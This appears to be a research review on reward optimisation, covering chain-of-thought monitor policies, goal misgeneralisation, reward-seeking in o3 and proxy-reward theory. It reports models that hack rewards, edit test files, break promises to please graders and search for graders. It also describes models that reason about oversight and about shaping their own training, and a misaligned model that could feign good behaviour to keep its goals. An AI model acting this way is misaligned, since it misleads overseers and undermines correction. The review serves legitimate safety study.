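Nanda also argues that a training signal can work even if it is possible to evade. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn reward, so good behaviour only has to be easier than evasion. This means an imperfect sensor can help at a moderate weight but do harm at a higher one. Suppose Middle earned 9.5 instead of 8. With w between 1.67 and 2.5, Middle would beat both Fast and the passage, and true spills would fall to 0.2. If the owner raised w above 2.5 to reduce spills further, the robot would switch to the passage and true spills would return to 0.5.

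*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively concludes that developers should train on some proxies, perhaps many, and reserve others for evaluation. It also recommends more targeted responses to bad behaviour than a penalty, such as repairing the task that allowed the behaviour, or having a model state the principle it violated and then training on that principle. The hope is that such training would also prevent versions of the behaviour that the monitor misses.

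Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest training the chain of thought without using a monitor. Their reward depends on mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the model's output. A model that plans to cheat and does so should therefore get a higher reward for writing the plan down than for hiding it. They tried this on three kinds of model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case.

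### Developers' policies on chains of thought

This debate has affected practice most in the treatment of the chain of thought. Rewarding only the final answer still shapes the reasoning, but mainly according to whether it helps the model reach that answer. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the reasoning can affect the reward directly, so the model can gain by making it look better.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but fragile, and asks leading developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Its report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) explains that a model rewarded for aligned-looking reasoning may leave out incriminating thoughts and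 misbehave anyway. OpenAI kept the policy after finding that it had graded some chains of thought by mistake. Anthropic has had similar accidents, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. It does not recommend publishing chains of thought, because that would put pressure on companies to tidy them up. It also asks developers to publish evaluations of how well people can monitor their models, and to consider rejecting changes that make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

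Keeping these measurements out of training is a default that other considerations can override. The Frontier Model Forum says process supervision, in which a grader scores the steps of a model's reasoning, might improve safety enough to justify training the chain of thought. It also accepts that monitoring the chain of thought will miss harms that require no complex reasoning.

Another recommendation is that, all else equal, developers should prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other tools give similar insight into a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, by September 2026, safety researchers were saying OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls monitorability a core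 pillar of its safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

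## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The policy-gradient update does not require an agent to try to earn reward, because it works the same way on an agent that has no concept of reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes that reward builds habits and aims into an agent without necessarily becoming one of those aims. People who discuss penalties, limits and monitors still often describe a trained agent as trying to earn reward.

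### Reward as reinforcement

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. During these episodes the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may later learn that the button triggers the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but past training has given it no reason to seek that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of clearing rubbish.

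Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task for no reward. He does not expect training to make reward an agent's main aim, although agents may develop weaker values about reward, as some people do. The essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. Turner has since corrected the original version's claim that reward strengthens the computations preceding it, which is not true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the network's computations change as a result.

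Some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict this view. Turner replies that the conditions for those proofs do not hold in the real world. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to its neighbours, would eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take it. But real agents learn from what they try, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

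Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but did not produce people who make that their overriding aim.

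### Three meanings of "optimise"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "optimise", which can refer to what training selects for, what the agent's behaviour maximises on the training tasks, or what the agent pursues in new situations. Suppose the delivery robot trains on a fast route marked with a green line and a slow route with no line. Its reward depends only on speed, so training selects for speed. Its behaviour on these two routes maximises both speed and time spent following green lines. Someone would have to paint the line on the slow route instead to find out which one the robot pursues.

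The reward does not determine the result of that test. Let the robot's score for a route be

$$\theta_g\,g+\theta_f\,f$$

where g and f are the strengths of the signals for "green" and "fast" in its input, and both weights θ start at zero. If g is 2 on a green route and f is 1 on a fast one, every update in training changes θ_g by twice as much as θ_f. Once the weights reach 2 and 1, the fast route scores 5 and the slow one 0, so the robot takes the fast route 99% of the time. When the line moves, the slow route scores 4 and the fast one 1, and the robot takes the slow route 95% of the time. If the two signals had been equally strong, it would take each route half the time.

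### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

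An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so a success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

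Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games.

| Source of reward in training | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, always in the maze's upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| A yellow line in a maze | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

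They also examined the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, separately from its critic, which estimates the return to expect from each state. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. Trained on the same rewards, the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

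To separate a misdirected agent from a merely confused one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The term p_agt averages over agents that pursue possible rewards R, and p_dev averages over arbitrary policies d that need not pursue anything. The weights η give each candidate's prior probability. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if test reward is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under p_agt than under p_dev. The result was reversed for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

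These experiments show that training an agent with a correct reward does not guarantee that it learns the intended goal. They are weaker evidence for Turner's claim that agents will not seek reward, because small networks trained on game images had little opportunity to learn what reward is.

### Why a capable agent might still seek reward

Some agents aim at reward by design. A planning agent that predicts the reward from several plans and carries out the one with the highest prediction is searching for reward, or at least for what it predicts will be rewarded. That prediction can be wrong in the same way a policy can. For example, a planner that relied on the CoinRun critic would head for the wall. Developers also tend to keep designs that get high reward, which favours any design that pursues it effectively.

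A different reply applies to agents that do not plan in this way. In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often the reward and the task come apart. Suppose a share f of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, the process that scores its outputs. These attempts earn r₁ on average and the others earn r₀. If an update changes each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage, with step size η, the share changes by

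$$\Delta f=\eta\,f(1-f)\,(r_1-r_0)$$

If the grader rewards exactly what the task requires, thinking about the grader may bring no benefit, in which case the share of attempts that do so stays the same. But if 20% of attempts consider the grader and pass 75% of the time, while the rest pass 60% of the time, one update with η = 1 raises the share to 22.4%. The share would rise by the same amount if reasoning about the grader accompanied careful work without causing the passes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

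Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replies to Christiano that reward might closely match task completion early in training, so that the agent comes to value the task. Once it understands its situation, it could avoid experiences that would change what it values. Christiano thinks this requires an unrealistically perfect match. Lukas Finnveden adds that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like.

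Varied training also helps less here than in CoinRun. Moving the coin separates it from the wall, but seeking reward earns reward wherever the coin is. Turner acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused computations. Suppose a model trains equally on ten tasks, each with its own useful cue, and a signal for "the grader will like this" is equally useful in all ten. If all the weights start at zero and each update changes the weights on the task's cue and the shared signal equally, the weight on the shared signal grows ten times as much as the weight on any single cue. This requires the model to have such a signal already, which language models could learn from text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case.

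### Reward hacking and reasoning about graders

Language models often hack their rewards, for example by hard-coding the answers that unit tests expect. Turner has replied that such hacks do not by themselves show reward-seeking, because a model can find an unintended solution without caring about the reward signal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without any general tendency to work out what graders reward.

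What a model learns from a hack also depends on the instructions it had at the time. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking in production training, in which training on overt hacks increased misaligned behaviour on other kinds of prompt. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by changing the training instructions to allow or request the hack. The reward can stay the same, but the hack now counts as following instructions. Some undesirable behaviour can still spread to other prompts.

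More direct evidence comes from what models write in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studied part of the o3 model's training that came before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. In one case, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement.

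During this training, metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. In one test, metagaming increased while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

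Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and deployment, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight in that test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

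The model's written thoughts do not establish a motive either. "This will get a high reward" may be a loose way of saying that an answer is good, or may echo text about AI systems. OpenAI found that the chain of thought often did not explain why the model misbehaved. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training, and the model showed no misaligned behaviour on a selection of tests from Anthropic's study.

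### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test, which Højmark and colleagues built, is to change what a model believes its grader rewards. If the model is seeking reward rather than following a fixed habit, its behaviour will change. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because models may recognise the test. One model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

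Højmark and colleagues instead train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers behaviour f and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. With R as the rate of behaviour f, and G and D as the grader and the other authority, the measure is

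$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the opposing authority. That authority is necessary because a model trying to help its users might otherwise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then received a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The researchers compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the same stage of training that OpenAI studied.

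| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would have broken its promise in both conditions if it had been acting from a habit of finishing tasks at any cost, and would have kept it in both if it had been firmly committed to honesty.

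The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices between other authorities changed less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Training a model to hack rewards had a larger effect. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style choice. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

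To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think this version had not fully learned its intended preference.

The results are strong evidence that o3's behaviour at this stage did not consist only of fixed habits, but they do not show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. To distinguish these two motives, one could offer a model reward without requiring it to complete the task, or observe it when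 it believes that grading can no longer affect anything it cares about.

### Reasoning about the update itself

A model that understands training may also try to influence what it learns. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without prompting, even in tests that do not mention training. For example, it sometimes considers that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later.

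This reasoning resembles that of Turner's robot, which leaves the button alone to avoid becoming a different robot. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. With the same reasoning, a misaligned model could behave well during training to keep its goals, then pursue them after deployment. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking, so a model may first learn to think about its grader and then about how the grader's scores will change it.

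*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports similar reasoning during reinforcement learning itself. The model sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. In other cases it asked for its output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward, which is hard to explain if its main aim was to maximise reward.

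## What happens to quantities the reward omits or mismeasures

As the delivery robot trained with a reward for speed alone, its spills rose from 0.23 to 0.5 per delivery. Training can greatly increase or decrease a quantity that the reward omits, even though it does not optimise that quantity.

### The covariance rule

One simple kind of update multiplies the probability of each action a by the exponential of its reward r(a), then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

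$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}}$$

For a small step size η, each probability changes by about ηπ(a)[r(a) − r̄], where r̄ is the average reward. Let z(a) be some other quantity, such as the spills that action a causes. Its average then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z\approx\eta\sum_a \pi(a)\,[r(a)-\bar r]\,z(a)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)$$

The covariance Cov(r, z) is the average of rz minus the product of the averages of r and z. It is positive if actions with high reward tend to have high z.

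When the robot takes its three routes equally often, the average of speed times spills is (5 + 1.6 + 0)/3 = 2.2. Average speed times average spills is 7.67 × 0.233 = 1.79, so the covariance is 0.41. With η = 0.1, the rule predicts 0.041 more spills per delivery after one update, and the exact calculation gives 0.040.

Evolutionary biologists use the same formula with fitness in place of reward, as *The Price equation program* (2018) explains. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) keeps a second term from the biologists' equation, which accounts for the average change in z between a parent and its offspring. The formula also needs a correction for neural networks, because they use the same weights in different situations, so an update that makes one action more likely in one situation also changes behaviour in others.

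*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that policy gradients match the biologists' equation only in a modified form called the natural gradient. The plain gradient also multiplies each score's change by the action's current probability, so when the actions are equally likely, the robot's spills rise a third as fast, at a rate of 0.14. When the probabilities are unequal, the plain gradient can even move a quantity in the opposite direction. Suppose the robot takes Fast, Middle and Slow with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and some quantity averages 1, 0 and 0.3 on them. The exponential update raises this quantity at a rate of 0.06, while the plain gradient lowers it at about the same rate.

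Covariance also predicts only how the average will change in the next training step. Suppose the robot passes no pedestrians on Fast, eight on Middle and one on Slow. When all three are equally likely, the covariance with speed is zero, but the average number of pedestrians passed falls from three to zero by the end of training.

### When valued things compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked where such changes end if optimisation continues. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot increases a proxy that covers only some of them. One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because space and users' attention are limited, the example caps the sum of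 the four squares at 100.

Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises at first, because revenue and engagement started too low, and falls once the system takes too much from the other two attributes. If optimisation settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the system can lower any that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

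A minimum of zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- The attributes share a limit, and lowering any one of them always makes room for more of another.
- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- The proxy stays fixed, increases with each attribute it covers, and omits at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.
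- For any level of true value, the possible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The fifth condition holds, for example, if each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, relative to the resources it uses, and some technical assumptions are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the general result.

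The theorem depends heavily on its first condition, because an omitted quantity that competes with nothing in the reward may stay the same or improve. The theorem is therefore a reason to ask what each omitted quantity competes with and how bad its worst value would be.

### Why safe substitutes are rare

A designer might hope to find a simpler reward that is always safe to use in place of the true one. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other:

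$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

The argument is easiest for agents that can draw one policy at random at the start and keep to it. Suppose neither of two rewards is constant and they never conflict, meaning that no policy beats another under one reward and loses to it under the other. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst policy. Any policy X earns as much under the first reward as a mixture that picks the best policy with probability α and otherwise picks the worst, and as much under the second reward as a mixture that does so with probability β. If α and β differed, a mixture with a probability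 halfway between them would beat X under one reward and lose to it under the other. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards produce the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that draw a fresh action at every step.

If the delivery robot's owner values each spill at −5, the Fast, Middle and Slow routes are truly worth 7.5, 7 and 5. Speed ranks them in the same order, so it is a safe substitute for true value when the robot must choose one fixed route. It is no longer safe when the robot can mix routes. Switching from always taking Middle to taking Fast on 70% of deliveries and Slow on the rest raises the average speed reward from 8 to 8.5 but lowers the true value from 7 to 6.75.

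The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, then for every reward there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In a finite environment, this covers the set of all deterministic policies. The theorem still applies when the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets allow small adjustments in every direction. It also does not apply to some infinite sets that do not allow such adjustments.

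Even when a safe proxy exists, the designer may not have chosen it. In another of their examples, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is a safe proxy, but a reward for the attic alone is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

Unhackability is a strict standard because a proxy fails it even if it conflicts with the true reward only on elaborate behaviour that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee against it, but how often hacking occurs has to be measured in experiments.

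### Misspecified rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on flawed rewards. They wrote nine for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. Some rewards gave a term the wrong weight, some measured a different concept, and some measured the right concept in too few places. For each reward, they trained neural networks of very different sizes.

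With five of the nine proxy rewards, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so motorway traffic flowed faster but the stopped car never completed its journey.

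In the COVID task, the reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see little sign of infection. Omission did no harm in the Atari game. Rewarding the agent for surviving without shooting also raised the score, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated in most tasks, even after training had lowered the true reward. They measured this correlation across 30 runs of the same policy, where chance events such as light traffic can raise both rewards at once, so a high correlation may mostly reflect luck. The covariance rule can still hold, because training responds only to differences that the agent's own choices make.

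### True quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a learned reward before its results get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons between answers, labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

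They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for instance, it rises to 2 at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

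Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This finding differs from Pan and colleagues' result, but it comes from only two policy sizes.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. With such noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises. The true reward can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as growing larger among unusual answers.

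The robot example shows the same curve on a small scale. If the owner values each spill at −9, the true values of the routes are 5.5 for Fast, 6.2 for Middle and 5 for Slow. Under the exponential update, training on speed first raises the average true value from 5.57 to 5.66 as the robot abandons Slow, then lowers it to 5.50 as Fast displaces Middle. The average peaks when the robot takes Fast on about 61% of deliveries, where the covariance between speed and true value reaches zero.

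*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain over the starting policy is at most

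$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. The limit on K holds because a policy close to the starting one cannot select very strongly.

If p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6, and a larger divergence cannot raise the limit on the gain. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

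### Recent experiments with language models

Two studies from 2026 put language models in small environments where researchers can compute the true reward exactly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a well-known set of small grid-based safety tests into text. Each test has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward in four of the tests. The models scored poorly on both rewards before training, and in two tests a gap opened between the two scores as the models learned.

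In Boat Race, an agent earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track and is meant to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward, while completing laps earns about 50 points of hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, an agent is meant to avoid a shortcut even when no supervisor is there to punish it. Two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 25 but a hidden reward of about 10.

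The researchers tried crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer history and adding a bonus for randomness, but none of these fixed the problem. They concluded that the models settle on an easy strategy before trying the safe one.

Their own figures suggest that poor exploration is only part of the explanation. A larger model that completed laps in Boat Race without training on the test averaged 24 points of observed reward, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut carries no penalty while the supervisor is away. Better exploration would have led the models to the safe behaviour, but they would have earned little or no extra observed reward for it.

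In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where reward hacking begins. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and could edit both the solution file and the file that tests it. The reward depended on whether the tests passed. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then imitated a common practice and first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the solutions had passed by cheating. Several models that had previously been honest now learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B did not. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

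| Training | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Did not emerge | Improved |
| Solutions with 1.2% cheating, then reinforcement learning | 96% | Collapsed |
| The same, with a penalty for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| The same, with a strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Cheating solutions removed, then reinforcement learning | Near zero | About 78% |

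The covariance rule suggests why a few examples can matter so much. A behaviour that never occurs has zero covariance with reward, so training cannot reinforce it. Once it occurs, its frequency can grow exponentially. Suppose cheating always passes and honest attempts pass half the time. Under the exponential update with η = 0.1, cheating grows from 1% of attempts to half of them in about 92 updates. Starting from 0.01%, it takes only about twice as long.

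The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the share of the same model's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, replaced the test file with laws and institutional rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose known loopholes had since been closed. They removed the fixes and rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of the historical ones. Sampling many answers from the untrained model found 54%, so the model could already find most of them before training. The set-up banned each loophole once the model had used it, which pushed the model to look for others. The 61% therefore measures what sustained search can find,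 and an ordinary training run might find much less.

### How far the remedies go

A fuller reward can fix an omission. Adding spills to the robot's reward at the right weight, for example, removes that gap completely. In *Countdown-Code*, the penalty worked because every cheat involved editing a file, which a simple comparison can detect. Few tasks have such a reliable sign of cheating, and penalising detected behaviour has other problems. Adding terms one at a time can also leave loopholes open. Liu and colleagues found that closing one loophole often led the model to a subtler one.

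Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward during optimisation. At each stage, the proxy should cover the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource adds the most value. At the start of the recommendation example, an extra unit of resource is worth 0.5 if spent on revenue and 0.07 if spent on well-being, so the proxy should cover revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, these figures are equal and the total is at its maximum of 20, so the designers should stop. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Designers must also know how much they value each attribute at that moment, including those that are hard to measure.

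A designer can also prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But in the recommendation example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for anything else, so the total stays at 16.

Developers of language models more often keep the whole policy close to one they trust, usually with a KL penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from this. It proves that, however little information about the true reward a proxy can contain, there is a proxy and a limit on optimisation that together do better than the starting policies, as long as those policies differ in quality. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the limit.

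Divergence also measures how much a policy has changed, but not what has changed. If one robot stops taking Slow and splits its deliveries evenly between Fast and Middle, and another stops taking Fast and splits its deliveries evenly between Middle and Slow, both move equally far from their starting policy. But the first averages 0.35 spills per delivery, and the second averages 0.1.

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy, and it works well if true quality rises before it falls. Someone still has to measure true quality to know when to stop. Sudden drops like those Pan and colleagues observed would give little warning, although theirs occurred as networks grew, not during a single training run. In Boat Race, the models adopted the exploit almost immediately, so no earlier version completed laps.

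### When a reward is complete enough

A reward has to rank correctly the policies that training might produce, but it never has to describe everything people value. If there are only a few candidate policies, the ranking can be checked pair by pair, but a powerful agent in an open environment has far too many. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a lossy compression of human aims. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may receive the same score.

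Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information a safe reward would need if an agent could optimise it without limit. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here V† is the lowest acceptable value, q is slightly above the average value from optimising an arbitrary reward, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. p_att is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p_att equal to one in a million, the divergence is 2.3 bits and the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. The designer must convey this much because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the reward must identify safe alternatives to each.

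The calculation assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. Real preferences are much more structured. For example, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising between similar outcomes would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument relies on a simplified model in which outcomes fall into groups with identical values.

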